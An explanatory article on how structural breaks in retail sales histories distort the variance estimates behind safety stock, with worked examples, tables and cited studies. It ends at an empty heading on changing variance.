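# Structural breaks in sales histories and the choice of data for estimating demand variance

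## Sales histories, forecast errors and safety stock

A sales history records how many units of a product a business sold in each day, week or month. Retailers and manufacturers use these records to forecast demand and to estimate how far demand is likely to differ from the forecast. They use that estimate to decide how much spare stock to hold. The estimate is usually a variance computed from past data, which works well as long as the future resembles the past. But demand can settle into a new pattern when, for example, a competitor opens nearby or a product loses its place on the shelf. Statisticians call a lasting change of this kind a structural break. After a break, the planner has to choose how much of the history to use, because a longer history supplies more observations but some of them reflect market conditions from before the change.

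### Sales and demand

Planners usually keep a separate sales history for each stock keeping unit (SKU), a product that a retailer stocks and counts separately. The history often covers a single store. Each history is a time series, a sequence of measurements of the same quantity at regular intervals. Most examples below use weekly intervals.

Planners want to know demand, but their records show sales, which match demand only while stock lasts. *The Data Debt of Stockouts* (2026) explains that four sales in a day mean customers wanted four units if stock remained at the end of the day, but at least four if the item sold out. *FreshRetailNet-50K* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a store that runs out of strawberries at 11 a.m. after selling 100, when customers would have bought 200. Its hourly data cover 863 perishable products at 898 stores in 18 Chinese cities. The chance of finding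 an item out of stock rose from under 2% after the 6 a.m. restocking to 26% by 8 p.m., and forecasts based on the raw sales underestimated demand by 7.37%.

A planner who treats sales limited by stockouts as true demand orders less, sells out sooner and records still lower sales. *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) examines this downward spiral in a stock simulation. *Know your time series*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, points out that a substitute's sales can overstate its own demand, because customers may buy it when the product they wanted is missing.

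Stockouts distort the variance as well as the average. If they limit sales only on the busiest days, demand looks steadier than it was. A stockout of several weeks adds a run of zeros, which makes demand look more erratic and is easy to mistake for a lasting drop in demand. A business that logs its stockouts can correct for them, and "demand" below means sales after that correction.

### Variability and uncertainty

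The variance is the average squared difference between a set of numbers and their mean. If sales over four weeks are 70, 90, 110 and 130, the mean is 100, the differences are −30, −10, 10 and 30, and the variance is 500. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, here about 22, and is in the same units as sales. With small samples, statisticians usually divide the sum of the squared differences by one less than the number of observations, which raises the standard deviation in this example to about 26. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, here 0.22 using the first figure, and allows comparison between products that sell in very different volumes.

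All of this describes how much demand varies. Safety stock, the stock a business holds beyond the forecast, depends instead on how far demand departs from that forecast. Saoud, Kourentzes and Boylan (2021), in *Approximations for the Lead Time Variance*, call the first variability and the second uncertainty, and warn that confusing them leads to the wrong stock levels.

For a seasonal product, the standard deviation of sales can be much larger than that of forecast errors. Suppose a shop sells about 200 bottles of sun cream a week for half the year and about 1,000 a week for the other half, and a forecaster who knows the calendar makes errors with a standard deviation of 40 bottles. Over the whole year, weekly demand has a mean of 600, a standard deviation of about 402 and a coefficient of variation of 0.67, which looks high. But the forecast already includes almost all of that variation,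 and the shop has ordered for it, so it needs safety stock only to cover the forecast errors.

Forecast errors can also vary slightly more than demand does. If demand hovers around a constant mean, the forecaster still has to estimate that mean, and the error in the estimate adds to the random variation in demand. The textbook chapter *Forecasting the Variance of Demand and Forecast Error* uses the variance of demand when the planner knows the mean and the variance of forecast error when the planner has to forecast it.

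An error history can therefore change either because customers become less predictable or because the forecasting gets better or worse while customers behave as before.

### The formula

Goods take time to arrive, and an order placed today has to cover demand until they do. The relevant error is the lead-time error: total demand over the lead time minus the total forecast for it. The standard formula is

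safety stock = k × standard deviation of lead-time errors

where k is a service factor that depends on the target service level. Prak, Teunter and Syntetos (2017), in *On the Calculation of Safety Stocks when Demand is Forecasted*, define that level as the probability that no stockout occurs in a replenishment cycle. If errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, k is about 1.64 for a 95% service level, 2.05 for 98% and 2.33 for 99%. With a lead time of one week, the sun cream needs about 82 spare bottles for 98% service. A planner who used the standard deviation of demand by mistake would hold about 826, more than four times an entire winter week's sales.

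A seller can set the target service level from the costs of missed sales and leftover stock. In an example from *Choice under uncertainty*, another chapter of the online textbook, a baker spends 10 cents on each bagel, sells it for $1.50 and gives away what is left at night. A missed sale costs $1.40 and a leftover bagel 10 cents, so the best service level is 1.40 / (1.40 + 0.10), or about 93%. With a forecast of 500 and a standard deviation of 80, the baker should make 618 bagels, of which 118 are safety stock.

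Safety stock will be wrong if the standard deviation used to calculate it is wrong. If the true standard deviation is 25% higher than the estimate, a planner who aims to run out in one cycle in 50 (a 98% service level) will run out in one in 20 (95%). The shape of the distribution also matters. Fernández-Palacios, Ceballos and Muñoz-Ocaña (2026), in *Safety stock calculation with heteroscedastic, autocorrelated and non-normal forecast errors*, tested 153 SKUs of a consumer goods company and rejected normality for 30.7% of them. For such products, a safety factor taken from the normal distribution may be wrong even when the standard deviation is right.

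The formula also assumes that forecast errors average zero. If every forecast is 50 units too high, the standard deviation of the errors is zero, and the remedy is to lower the forecast. Many systems compute the root mean squared error instead of the standard deviation, which in this case would be 50.

### From one week to the whole lead time

Forecasting systems commonly report errors for forecasts made one week ahead, but lead times often run to several weeks. The usual shortcut is to multiply the one-week standard deviation by the square root of the lead time in weeks. When weekly errors are independent and equally variable, their variances add up, so the total error over four weeks has four times the variance of one week's error and twice the standard deviation, for example 200 instead of 100.

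The square-root rule does not hold when weekly forecast errors are correlated. If weeks in which demand exceeds the forecast tend to follow one another, their errors cancel less, and the variance of the total exceeds the sum of the weekly variances by twice the covariance of each pair of weeks. With a correlation of 0.35 between neighbouring weeks and none between weeks further apart, the four-week standard deviation in the example is 247, not 200. That correlation is realistic. Fernández-Palacios and colleagues found strong positive correlation between successive weekly errors in 50.3% of the SKUs they studied, with an average of 0.35 in that group and a maximum of 0.69. The company in their study had been using the square-root rule.

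Correlation arises even when demand in one week has no bearing on demand in the next, as Prak and colleagues showed. Suppose the forecaster averages the last 12 weeks and the average happens to come out 5 units too low. The forecast is then 5 units too low for every week of the lead time, and the mistake accumulates in full. Write σ² for the variance of weekly demand, V for the variance of the forecast around the true mean, and L for the lead time in weeks. The variance of the lead-time error is

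Lσ² + L²V

whereas scaling up the one-week error variance gives only Lσ² + LV. For a 12-week average V is σ²/12, and with a four-week lead time the correct safety stock is 11% higher than the shortcut implies. In the cases they worked through, traditional methods set safety stocks up to 30% too low and left service levels up to 10% below target. V shrinks as the average takes in more weeks. This is the basic statistical argument for a long history, and it holds only if the mean has stayed where it was.

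The square-root rule does much worse when the mean changes over time. Saoud and colleagues worked out the case in which each week's demand equals the previous week's plus a random step. Over four weeks, the true standard deviation is about 5.5 times the one-week figure, but the rule gives only 2 times. When errors tend to alternate in sign, the rule instead overstates the risk. Their remedy is to add up the actual errors over each past lead time and take the standard deviation of those totals, which accounts for the correlations without modelling them.

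In simulations with wandering demand, a forecasting model of the wrong form and six periods to cover, the shortcut fell 24 percentage points short of a 95% target, while the method based on totals fell about 6 points short. With stable demand, the totals method sometimes overshot the target, by up to 5 points. On 111 daily series of dairy and cheese sales from an American retailer, it again came closest to the 95% target. However, it needs a lot of data. A year contains 52 weekly errors but only 13 separate four-week totals, and overlapping totals, while more numerous, share most of their weeks. A planner who uses totals therefore has a stronger reason to include old data.

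### What counts as a structural break

*Forecasting with breaks* (Clements and Hendry, 2006) defines a structural break as a permanent change in the parameters of a model. In a simple model of a sales history, demand might be the sum of a level, a trend, a seasonal effect, a response to price and random variation. Any of these can break, and each break produces a different pattern in the forecast errors.

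A break in the level, or level shift, moves average demand up or down. If average demand rises from 100 to 140 a week and the forecast stays at 100, errors average +40 until the forecaster revises the forecast. A break in trend produces errors that start small and grow. When the seasonal pattern changes, perhaps because customers begin their Christmas shopping in November, the errors cluster in certain months, positive in some and negative in others. A change in the response to price produces errors mostly in weeks when the price moves.

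In a variance break, average demand stays the same but demand varies more or less around it. Hansen (2012), in the lecture slides *Structural Breaks*, writes this as an error variance that has one value up to a certain date and another afterwards. Such a break may not change the forecast, but it changes the range of likely outcomes, and safety stock depends on that range. A planner who watches only for forecasts that are consistently too high or too low will miss the break.

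Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016) make a related distinction about economic forecasting in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*. They start with a model that is exactly right, then let its parameters change. A shift in the long-run mean biases every later forecast. If all the parameters except that mean change, the errors still average zero, but their variance increases. Forecast errors can therefore look much the same whether customers have become more sensitive to price or more erratic.

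Several other events resemble breaks. Seasonality moves demand a great deal, but it follows a known calendar and the pattern stays the same. A promotion lifts sales temporarily; in the data of Wang and colleagues, the median lift was 1.43 times normal sales. Whether a promotion disturbs the forecast errors depends on whether the forecaster knew about it. An outlier is a single odd observation, such as a bulk order or a typing mistake. Tsay (1988), in *Outliers, level shifts, and variance changes in time series*, treats the three events in his title as separate problems and calls them commonplace, though analysts often ignore them.

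Chen and Liu (1993), in *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series*, put one-off events and level shifts on a single scale. Suppose demand jumps by 100 units, and a fixed fraction of the jump survives from each week to the next. The jump is a one-week outlier if the fraction is zero, a permanent level shift if it is one, and a temporary change if it is in between. At 0.7, the value they recommend for detecting temporary changes, the extra demand runs 100, 70, 49, 34 and so on. They also showed that the estimated effect at the last observation in a series is the same whichever type the analyst assumes. A planner who sees an odd figure this week therefore cannot tell from the sales record alone whether it is a fluke or the start of a new level. To find out, the planner needs sales from later weeks or knowledge from outside the data, such as news that a rival has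 closed.

Gradual drift is the hardest of these to separate from a break. The level moves a little every week, and no single date marks the change. Real breaks can look similar. Castle and colleagues note that shifts usually take time to work through and rarely leave a neat step in the data. A new competitor, for example, may need months to win its share of customers. The distinction is partly a matter of convenience, and a change counts as a break when it is fast enough, relative to the length of the history, to be usefully described in terms of before and after.

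### The choice of errors

Advice conflicts on what to do with data from before a break. *Know your time series* advises forecasters to keep old data because a longer history contains more of the ups and downs a market may see again, and because many forecasting models adjust to change automatically. The second reason is weaker for safety stock. A forecast may adapt to a new level within weeks, but an ordinary standard deviation gives an error from four years ago the same weight as last week's. Fernández-Palacios, Ceballos and Muñoz-Ocaña (2026), in *Beyond recency and magnitude*, argue that past errors are useful only insofar as they represent future uncertainty, and that most research on safety stock takes the error sample as given and goes straight to modelling it. The safety stock formula needs one standard deviation, so someone has to decide which past errors to calculate it from.

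## How a break distorts the overall variance

The simplest choice is to use the whole sales history. This gives the overall variance, which is calculated as if demand had one mean and one spread throughout. After a break that is no longer true, and the size of the error depends on what changed, by how much and how long ago.

### The decomposition

A week's demand can differ from the overall mean for two reasons. It differs from the mean of its own segment, the stretch of history between two breaks, and the segment's mean differs from the overall mean. Squaring the total difference gives the square of each part plus a cross term. Within a segment, the differences from the segment's own mean add up to zero, so the cross terms cancel over the whole history. This leaves

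overall variance = average within-segment variance + variance between segment means

where each segment counts in proportion to its number of weeks.

The second part has a simple form when the history contains one level shift. Write d for the size of the shift and p for the share of weeks that come after it. The overall mean lies pd away from the old level and (1 − p)d away from the new one, so the variance between the segment means is

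(1 − p)(pd)² + p((1 − p)d)² = p(1 − p)d²

Doubling the shift quadruples the added variance, and a fall in sales adds as much as a rise of the same size. A shift of size d adds the most variance, d²/4, when it comes in the middle of the history.

Axt and Fried (2020), in *On variance estimation under shifts in the mean*, measured the distortion in simulated series of 1,000 observations with a true variance of 1. With no shift, the mean squared error of the ordinary sample variance was 0.002. One shift of two standard deviations at a random date raised it to 0.54, and one of four standard deviations raised it to 8.58. Doubling the shift therefore multiplied the error by about 16, as the formula implies once its result is squared. Three shifts of two standard deviations raised the error to 18.4. All of these shifts were upward, which Axt and Fried chose as the harder case. In a sales history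 that moves both up and down, the levels are closer together and the distortion is smaller.

### A level shift and a variance break compared

Suppose an item sells an average of 100 units a week for 156 weeks and then 160 a week for 52 weeks, always with a standard deviation of 20. Here p is 0.25 and d is 60, so the shift adds 0.25 × 0.75 × 60² = 675 to a within-segment variance of 400. The overall variance is 1,075 and the overall standard deviation is 32.8. With a lead time of one week and a 98% target, the planner multiplies 32.8 by 2.05 and holds 67 units of safety stock. If the forecast has already moved up to 160, 41 units would meet the target. The other 26 units reduce stockouts from the targeted one week in 50 to about one in 2,500.

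Now suppose average sales stay at 100, but the standard deviation rises from 20 to 40 after week 156. The segment means are equal, so the overall variance is the weighted average of the two variances, 0.75 × 400 + 0.25 × 1,600 = 700. This gives a standard deviation of 26.5, so the planner holds 54 units of safety stock when the item now needs 82. The real service level is about 91%, so the item runs out about one week in 11.

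A level shift on its own always inflates the estimate. A variance break can make it too high or too low, because the overall variance lies between the old variance and the new one. The table gives the results for four breaks after week 156 of 208, assuming that the forecast equals current average demand.

| Break | Current standard deviation | Overall standard deviation | Safety stock needed | Safety stock held | Real service level |
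|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rises from 100 to 160 | 20 | 32.8 | 41 | 67 | over 99.9% |
| Standard deviation rises from 20 to 40 | 40 | 26.5 | 82 | 54 | 91% |
| Standard deviation falls from 40 to 20 | 20 | 36.1 | 41 | 74 | over 99.9% |
| Mean and standard deviation both rise | 40 | 37.1 | 82 | 76 | 97% |

When the mean and the standard deviation both rise, the two distortions nearly cancel. The safety stock is then about right by accident, so a planner who checked only the service level would see little wrong with the method.

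Waiting for more data corrects the estimate only slowly. After the level shift, the standard deviation around each level is still 20, but the overall standard deviation rises from 22.1 after four weeks to 25.6 after 13 weeks, 32.8 after a year and 36.1 after three years. It starts to fall only after that point, when each level accounts for half the history. After the rise in variability, the estimate moves towards the true value, but three years later it has reached only 31.6, which gives a service level of about 95%.

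The surplus stock after a level shift disappears if the planner also forecasts from the whole history. The forecast is then 115 units, and 67 units of safety stock bring the total to 182. The service level is about 87%, because the forecast is 45 units too low and the surplus safety stock covers only 26 of them.

Some businesses also tie safety stock to the forecast, which can enlarge the error. The consumer goods company studied by Fernández-Palacios and colleagues converts its safety stock into a fixed number of days of forecast demand. A planner who did this with the whole-history figures for the level-shift item would convert 67 units into about four days of sales at the overall mean of 115 a week. At the new forecast of 160 a week, the same number of days would come to about 94 units, more than twice what the item needs.

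### Errors from an adaptive forecast

A level shift does much less harm when the variance is estimated from the errors of a forecast that follows demand instead of from sales. The simplest such forecast, the naive forecast, repeats last week's sales. Its error is the change in sales from one week to the next, and a lasting shift affects only one of those changes. For this reason, as *Autocovariance Estimation in the Presence of Changepoints* (2021) explains, a few shifts in the mean have a negligible effect on the covariances of the changes in a long series. For the level-shift item, the naive errors would have a variance of 800 without the shift, twice the weekly variance, because each error contains the random variation of two weeks. The shift raises this variance to about 817 and the standard deviation from 28.3 to 28.6.

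Simple exponential smoothing adapts more gradually. Each week it moves the forecast a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest sales figure. With a fraction of 0.3, the errors after the shift average 60 units in the first week, then 42, 29, 21 and 14, and they drop below 2 by the eleventh week. Over all 208 weeks, these errors raise the standard deviation of the forecast errors from 21.7 to 22.4 and the safety stock by less than two units. They matter more in a short estimation window, and in the 13 weeks that start with the shift, the root mean squared error is about 32.

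If a model assumes that demand returns to a fixed long-run mean, its forecasts stay too close to the old level and never fully adjust to the shift. *Model based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (2019) works out a case in which the expected error equals the whole shift in the first period and a constant fraction of it in every later one. If that fraction were a half, the level-shift item would sell an average of 30 units more than forecast every week after the first. The errors would then have a level shift too, and the formula would apply to them with d = 30.

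Adaptation gives no such protection against a variance break. The smoothed forecast follows the level of demand, but its errors grow after the break and stay larger. For the item whose standard deviation doubled, the standard deviation of the smoothing errors rises from 21.7 to 43.4. Estimating it from the whole history gives 28.7, so the service level is again about 91%.

### The coefficient of variation

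Planners often use the coefficient of variation to judge how hard a product is to forecast. For the level-shift item, it is 0.20 before the shift and 0.125 after it, but 0.285 over the whole history. The item looks more erratic than it was in either period because the overall standard deviation measures distances from the overall mean of 115, and sales never varied around that level. *Know your forecastability (and maybe save your job)* (2015), a post by the software company SAS, raises a related objection to using a year's mean as a benchmark forecast, which is that nobody knows that mean until the year is over.

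In *How Good Is a "Good" Forecast?*, Morlidge describes series that drift away from their mean for several periods at a time. The drift raises the coefficient of variation, but the naive errors stay small because neighbouring observations are similar. A single level shift has the same effect. Morlidge later examined 11,000 products with monthly forecasts over two years and found that forecast errors tended to fall relative to naive errors as the coefficient of variation rose, though the volatile products did not necessarily have small errors. Morlidge was unsure why forecasts for the steadier products did so badly, but suggested ill-judged manual changes or overfitted models as possible causes.

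The coefficient of variation does give some indication of forecast error. In the SAS collection *Business Forecasting*, Sean Schubert finds that it accounts for 30% of the differences in percentage error among one region's products, although many products with a low coefficient of variation still had large errors. Schubert also fitted a model to more than 70,000 items, with all the explanatory factors on a common scale. Sales volume had the largest coefficient in the model, 0.89, followed by the naive error at 0.29 and the coefficient of variation at 0.13. In the same book, John Boylan distinguishes the stability of a series from its forecastability, since a volatile series may be easy to predict if it follows another series with a lag.

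The break makes the level-shift item look hard to forecast by its coefficient of variation, but another measure misleads in the opposite direction and makes it look easy. *Know your time series* divides the standard deviation of the series by that of the errors from a benchmark forecast, and treats a ratio above 1 as a sign that a better method than a long-run average may be worthwhile. With exponential smoothing as the benchmark, the level-shift item's ratio is 32.8 / 22.4, or about 1.5. Within either segment the ratio is 0.92, so smoothing is slightly worse there than that segment's own mean.

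Gardner and Acar (2016), in *The forecastability quotient reconsidered*, examined the ratio on 1,629 monthly series, about 200 of which contained level shifts. They question the need for the ratio and recommend comparing forecast errors with naive errors instead. One level shift barely affects that comparison, since the standard deviation of the smoothing errors is 0.77 times that of the naive errors without the shift and 0.78 times with it.

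### Demand classes

Many businesses sort products into classes by their coefficient of variation and plan each class differently. In XYZ analysis, X items have steady demand, Y items vary more and Z items are erratic. Priceva, a software vendor, sets the boundaries at 10% and 25%. By these, the level-shift item belongs in class Y both before and after the shift, but the whole history puts it in Z. Boundaries differ widely. *XYZ*, an online reference page, uses 50% and 100%, which would put the item in class X in all three cases. When the boundaries are lower, a smaller shift can move a steady product into a different class.

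A second scheme sorts products by the squared coefficient of variation and the average interval between demands. frePPLe's *Demand classification* gives the usual boundaries as 0.49 for the squared coefficient and 1.32 for the interval. Products with short intervals are smooth if their quantities vary little and erratic if they vary a lot. Products with long intervals are intermittent if their quantities vary little and lumpy if they vary a lot. Only a large level shift pushes a smooth product's squared coefficient above 0.49. Suppose a product sells 20 units a week with a standard deviation of 10, and later 100 a week with a standard deviation of 20. Its squared coefficient is 0.25 in the first period and 0.04 in the second, so it is smooth in both. If the two periods are equally long, the overall figure is 0.51 and the product counts as erratic.

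When customers change how often they buy an item, the average interval between sales over its whole history can hide a change in its demand class. If an item sells every week for three years and then once every four weeks for a year, its average interval is about 1.23 weeks. By that average, it still counts as having regular demand, although it now sells only every four weeks. Stockouts and recording errors can produce similar gaps, and Svetunkov and Sroginis (2025) warn in *Why do zeroes happen?* that mistreating such zeroes can lead to the choice of unsuitable forecasting methods.

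The class can matter a great deal because some planning software uses it to choose forecasting methods. Mastering SAP describes a system that automatically chooses a statistical forecasting profile using classes based on sales volume and volatility. A level shift could therefore change a product's forecasting method even though its demand is as regular as before. *Expert Commentary*, from the consultancy Bain, suggests basing the classes on the volatility of errors from a benchmark model, which would remove most of the effect of a level shift if the model adapts to the new level. *Accuracy Is Not Service* (2026), a benchmark for products with irregular demand, instead puts items with level shifts in separate groups within the intermittent and lumpy classes.

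### When the overall variance remains valid

With no break in the history, the overall variance and the within-segment variance are the same, so the planner has good reason to use all the data. A small break has little effect on the estimate. A level shift of half a standard deviation, three quarters of the way through the history, raises the estimated standard deviation by 2.3%, much less than the sampling error of about 10% in an estimate from one year of weekly data. If a larger shift is unlikely to recur, the planner can subtract each segment's mean before pooling the data.

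Recurring level shifts need different treatment. Suppose demand alternates between 100 and 160 units a week, is at the higher level a quarter of the time, and the item must be ordered before anyone can tell which level will apply. The best forecast of average demand is then 115, and the overall standard deviation of 32.8 correctly measures the uncertainty around it. A safety stock of 41 units, based on the within-segment variance, would give a service level of only 85%, while the 67 units based on the overall variance would give about 97%. The latter still falls short of the 98% target because demand with two levels does not follow a normal distribution.

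Even if shifts recur, the overall variance is too high for a planner who can see the current level and reorder every week. If a shift comes about once a year, the chance of one in any given week is about 2%. This adds about 0.02 × 0.98 × 60² = 71 to the variance and raises the standard deviation to 21.7, still far below the overall 32.8. A longer lead time makes a shift before the goods arrive more likely, so the right figure is closer to the overall one.

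When calm and volatile periods alternate unpredictably, safety stock based on the overall variance comes close to the target service level on average. If the standard deviation is 20 in three quarters of weeks and 40 in the rest, a constant safety stock of 54 units gives a service level of 99.7% in calm weeks and 91% in volatile ones, or 97.6% overall. Most stockouts still occur in the volatile weeks. Fernández-Palacios and colleagues cite earlier research that also found that constant safety stock protects too much when risk is low and too little when it is high.

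Whether past breaks will recur is a judgement about the market, which a planner can settle from the sales record only if it contains several breaks. Fernández-Palacios and colleagues left 2020 out of their sample because of the pandemic, citing an industry figure that almost half of all volume had extreme forecast errors that year. Excluding that year suits a planner who expects no similar disruption in the period the stock has to cover, but one who thinks another is likely would need to allow for errors of that size.

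## How often sales histories contain breaks

If lasting changes in demand were rare, a planner could use the overall variance for most products and correct the exceptions by hand. Retailers and researchers have described many events that cause such changes, but there is much less evidence on how many sales histories contain a lasting change.

### Causes in ordinary trading

New competitors and store openings can move demand from one shop to another. *Forecasting retailer product sales in the presence of structural change* (Huang, Fildes and Soopramanien, 2019) reports that the German discount chain Aldi opened more than 400 stores in the United States in 2014 and changed people's grocery shopping habits. Similarly, when a shop closes, sales at its neighbours may rise even though people in the area buy no more than before. *Retail forecasting* (Fildes, Ma and Kolassa, 2018) describes a move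 in Britain from large out-of-town stores to more frequent local shopping. In response, Tesco sold 14 sites in 2015 that it had earmarked for stores, and in 2018 Marks & Spencer proposed closing more than a tenth of its shops.

A lasting price change also changes the level of sales, and a new package can change the unit of measurement. If a manufacturer doubles the size of a packet and customers buy the same amount of the product, the number of packets sold halves, and so does its standard deviation. Argente, Lee and Moreira (2018) note in *How do Firms Grow?* that a product's features rarely change without a new barcode, so the new version usually starts a new history. A break then appears only when a planner joins the two histories to get a longer one.

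Changes in promotions are less obvious in the sales record because they mainly affect weeks when the product is on promotion. Huang and colleagues give the example of a retailer that replaces "buy one, get one free" with "buy one, get the second half price", or moves its advertising from printed flyers to a mobile app. They also cite earlier research in which a store introduced its own brand, which made shoppers less sensitive to the prices of premium brands and more sensitive to those of second-tier brands.

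Even without any such event, sales change as a product ages. Argente and colleagues followed consumer goods sold in American stores from 2006 to 2015. The median product lasted between three and four years, and after the first few quarters its sales fell for most of its life. In the published version of the study, *The Life Cycle of Products* (2024), Argente, Lee and Moreira attribute the decline to competition from newer products, including the same firm's. A steady decline, which is a form of drift, adds less to the overall variance than a sudden shift of the same size. A fall of 60 units spread evenly over the history adds 60²/12 = 300 to the variance, while a single shift of 60 units in the middle adds 900.

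Sales can also change quickly just after a launch, so the first months of a history can be a poor guide to the rest. Fader, Hardie and Huang (2004), in *A Dynamic Changepoint Model for New Product Sales Forecasting*, studied a new juice drink available to 2,799 panel members in two test markets. They fitted a model with stable buying rates to the first 26 weeks. It tracked those weeks well, but its forecast of cumulative sales at week 52 was 23% too high, which suggests that buyers bought the drink less often as they gained experience with it.

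### Online shopping and the pandemic

By 2017, online sales made up 17.6% of retail trade in Britain and 14.8% in the United States, but only 3.4% in Italy, according to the 2018 review by Fildes and colleagues. The pandemic sped up the change. In *Post-script*, an update to that review, Fildes, Kolassa and Ma report that Chinese online sales rose 7.3% in the first half of 2020 while total retail sales of consumer goods fell 9.9%. They presume that most of the online growth was a shift between channels and not extra demand. Such a shift lowers the level of sales in a shop's history and raises it in the history of the warehouse that fills online orders, even if total demand stays the same.

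The pandemic also led customers to make fewer trips to the stores that stayed open and buy more on each trip, which Fildes and colleagues say made demand lumpier and more variable. This can produce a variance break with no level shift. Suppose an average of 100 customers a week arrive independently and each buy one unit of a product. Weekly sales then have a variance of about 100. If an average of 50 customers each buy two units instead, mean sales are still 100, but the variance is 50 × 2² = 200 and the standard deviation rises from 10 to about 14.

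Some products had much larger disruptions. Panic buying emptied shelves, and demand patterns broke for face masks, hand sanitiser, jigsaw puzzles and cat litter boxes. Shops that served commuters lost much of their trade when people began to work from home.

Only lasting changes count as structural breaks. Fildes and colleagues thought the huge response to promotions on staples such as olive oil was unlikely to recur, but they expected demand for masks and sanitiser to stay above its old level for years. They were unsure how many office workers would return. As of September 2021, they had found no published retail forecasting research that focused on the pandemic's retailer-level effects. The pandemic therefore shows that one event can disturb many products at once, but it does not show what share of sales histories changed permanently.

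### Breaks in total US retail sales

The effects of large shocks are easier to see in national totals. Abdikhadir and Chong (2025), in *Rethinking Nonstationarity in Time Series*, fitted a trend made of connected straight lines to the logarithm of monthly US retail sales from January 2004 to August 2024. They started with ten possible breaks and reduced the number until every remaining break was statistically significant, which left six.

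| Period | Trend growth per month |
|---|---|
| January 2004 to July 2008 | 0.35% |
| July 2008 to February 2009 | −2.5% |
| February 2009 to December 2011 | 0.57% |
| December 2011 to October 2019 | 0.27% |
| October 2019 to April 2020 | −0.8% |
| April 2020 to May 2021 | 1.9% |
| May 2021 to August 2024 | 0.29% |

All six breaks belong to either the financial crisis or the pandemic. After the pandemic, sales again grew at almost the same rate as before, but their level was roughly 16% above the old trend.

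The break dates depend partly on the model's settings. Abdikhadir and Chong required at least six months between breaks, and they acknowledge that the break in October 2019 comes before the pandemic affected sales. They also allowed no break in the last tenth of the data, so the model could not have found one after August 2022. Because they assumed a constant error variance, their results cannot show whether sales became more or less variable.

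These breaks do not carry over to individual products. Retail totals are usually in money, so higher prices can raise them without any increase in units sold. Totals also combine products whose sales move in different directions. During the pandemic, shop sales generally fell sharply, except at grocery supermarkets. Conversely, a new competitor can halve an item's sales at one shop without visibly affecting the national total.

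Random variation also matters much more for a single item. In the model of US retail sales, monthly random shocks have a standard deviation of about 2%, so a lasting fall of 10% stands out quickly. Trapero, Cardós and Kourentzes (2018), in *Empirical safety stock estimation based on kernel and GARCH models*, studied 229 household and personal care products from a British manufacturer. The root mean squared error of their weekly forecasts averaged 64% of a product's mean sales. If weekly demand varied that much around its level, a planner would need more than six years of data on each side of a 10% fall before the difference between the two averages reached twice its standard error. Few products last that long. The fall would also have little effect on safety stock, since it would raise the overall standard deviation by at most 0.3%.

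### Tests on individual items

Huang and colleagues looked for breaks in the sales of individual items. They used 202 weeks of data, from the start of 2001, on 1,831 SKUs in 28 product categories, with each category's SKUs all from one store. The data included prices, advertising and displays. For each SKU, they fitted a regression of the logarithm of sales on the item's recent sales, its price and promotions, those of selected competitors, a trend, the season and nine holidays. Each regression used 160 weeks of data. They moved this period forward two weeks at a time, which gave 18 starting points for forecasts of up to eight weeks ahead.

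They looked for breaks with the Chow test, which checks whether a regression's coefficients differ before and after a chosen date. They ran it at 152 of the 160 weeks and concluded that a model had changed if any of the p-values fell below 0.001. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if nothing has changed. In most settings, more than 99% of the models met this criterion for a change.

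Taken literally, this means demand for almost every item changed within about three years. Repeated testing alone cannot explain so many failures. If each test has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 152 tests have at most a 15.2% chance of producing one or more. The actual chance would be lower because tests at neighbouring dates use almost the same data.

The 0.1% figure, however, assumes independent, normally distributed errors with a constant variance. Retail sales often have spikes that a regression does not fully explain, such as an unusually successful promotion. The earliest and latest tests have only about four weeks on one side of the date, so a single spike there can make a model fail. A few unusually variable weeks can have the same effect even if the coefficients have not changed. Huang and colleagues repeated their evaluation with tests at only 70% of the weeks and got consistent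 forecasting results, but this does not show how many failures were false alarms. Running the same tests on simulated sales with realistic spikes but no breaks would be one way to find out.

A genuine failure of the test does not necessarily indicate a level shift. The test also responds to a change in the effect of a competitor's price, or to coefficients that drift slowly. Huang and colleagues expected the effects of marketing to change gradually, so they preferred the term "structural change" to "structural break".

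The choice of items, by contrast, may lead to an underestimate of how often breaks occur. To enter the sample, an SKU had to sell in at least 90% of the 202 weeks (nearly four years). Since the median product in the American scanner data lasted only three to four years, this rule excludes many newly launched and discontinued items, whose sales may change the most.

### Forecast accuracy after allowing for breaks

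If breaks were common and large, forecasts that allowed for them should be noticeably better. Huang and colleagues tried two remedies on the models that failed the test. The first averaged the forecasts from estimating the model on ten different windows. The second, known as intercept correction, added the average of the model's last 16 weekly errors to each forecast. They later repeated the comparison on 1,605 SKUs from another 28 stores.

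The table gives the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) for forecasts one to eight weeks ahead. MASE is the average size of the forecast errors divided by the average week-to-week change in sales, so lower is better.

| Method | 1,831 SKUs, all weeks | 1,831 SKUs, weeks without promotions | 1,605 SKUs, all weeks | 1,605 SKUs, weeks without promotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance for breaks | 0.6915 | 0.604 | 0.7669 | 0.622 |
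| Average over ten windows | 0.6900 | 0.602 | 0.7650 | 0.618 |
| Intercept correction | 0.6896 | 0.598 | 0.7592 | 0.605 |

In the first sample, averaging over windows reduced the error by only 0.2%. The regression that ignored breaks had an error 11% lower than that of a simple method some retailers use, which smooths ordinary sales and adds the increase from the last promotion. Good data on prices and promotions therefore improved the forecasts far more than averaging did.

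But the ten windows were too similar to test whether old data did any harm. They all ended at week 160 and started at every second week from week 1 to week 19, so even the shortest contained 142 weeks. If a break came a year before the end, data from before the break would make up 68% of the longest window and 63% of the shortest, and the ten forecasts would differ very little. Only a break in the first 18 weeks could fall outside any of the windows. The result doesn't show how a window of one or two years would have performed.

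Intercept correction relies on much more recent data, and its results are more informative. In the second sample, it reduced the error by 2.7% in weeks without promotions, which suggests that ordinary sales had moved away from the level the model predicted. It did worse in promotion weeks, raising the error in the first sample from 1.294 to 1.316. It reduced errors by 5.1% for milk and 3.9% for yogurt but increased them by 4.9% for hot dogs and 4.4% for soup. A plausible reason for the increases is that unusual promotional weeks distort the average of the last 16 errors.

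There is good evidence that mean demand for a typical item changes over three or four years. Sales decline through most of a product's life, and recent errors help somewhat to predict the next ones. The evidence does not establish how many items have an abrupt level shift, or how many of those shifts are large enough to distort safety stock. The failure rate of over 99% suggests that these regressions are rarely stable, but it does not measure the probability that a particular history contains a break.

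### Evidence of changing variance

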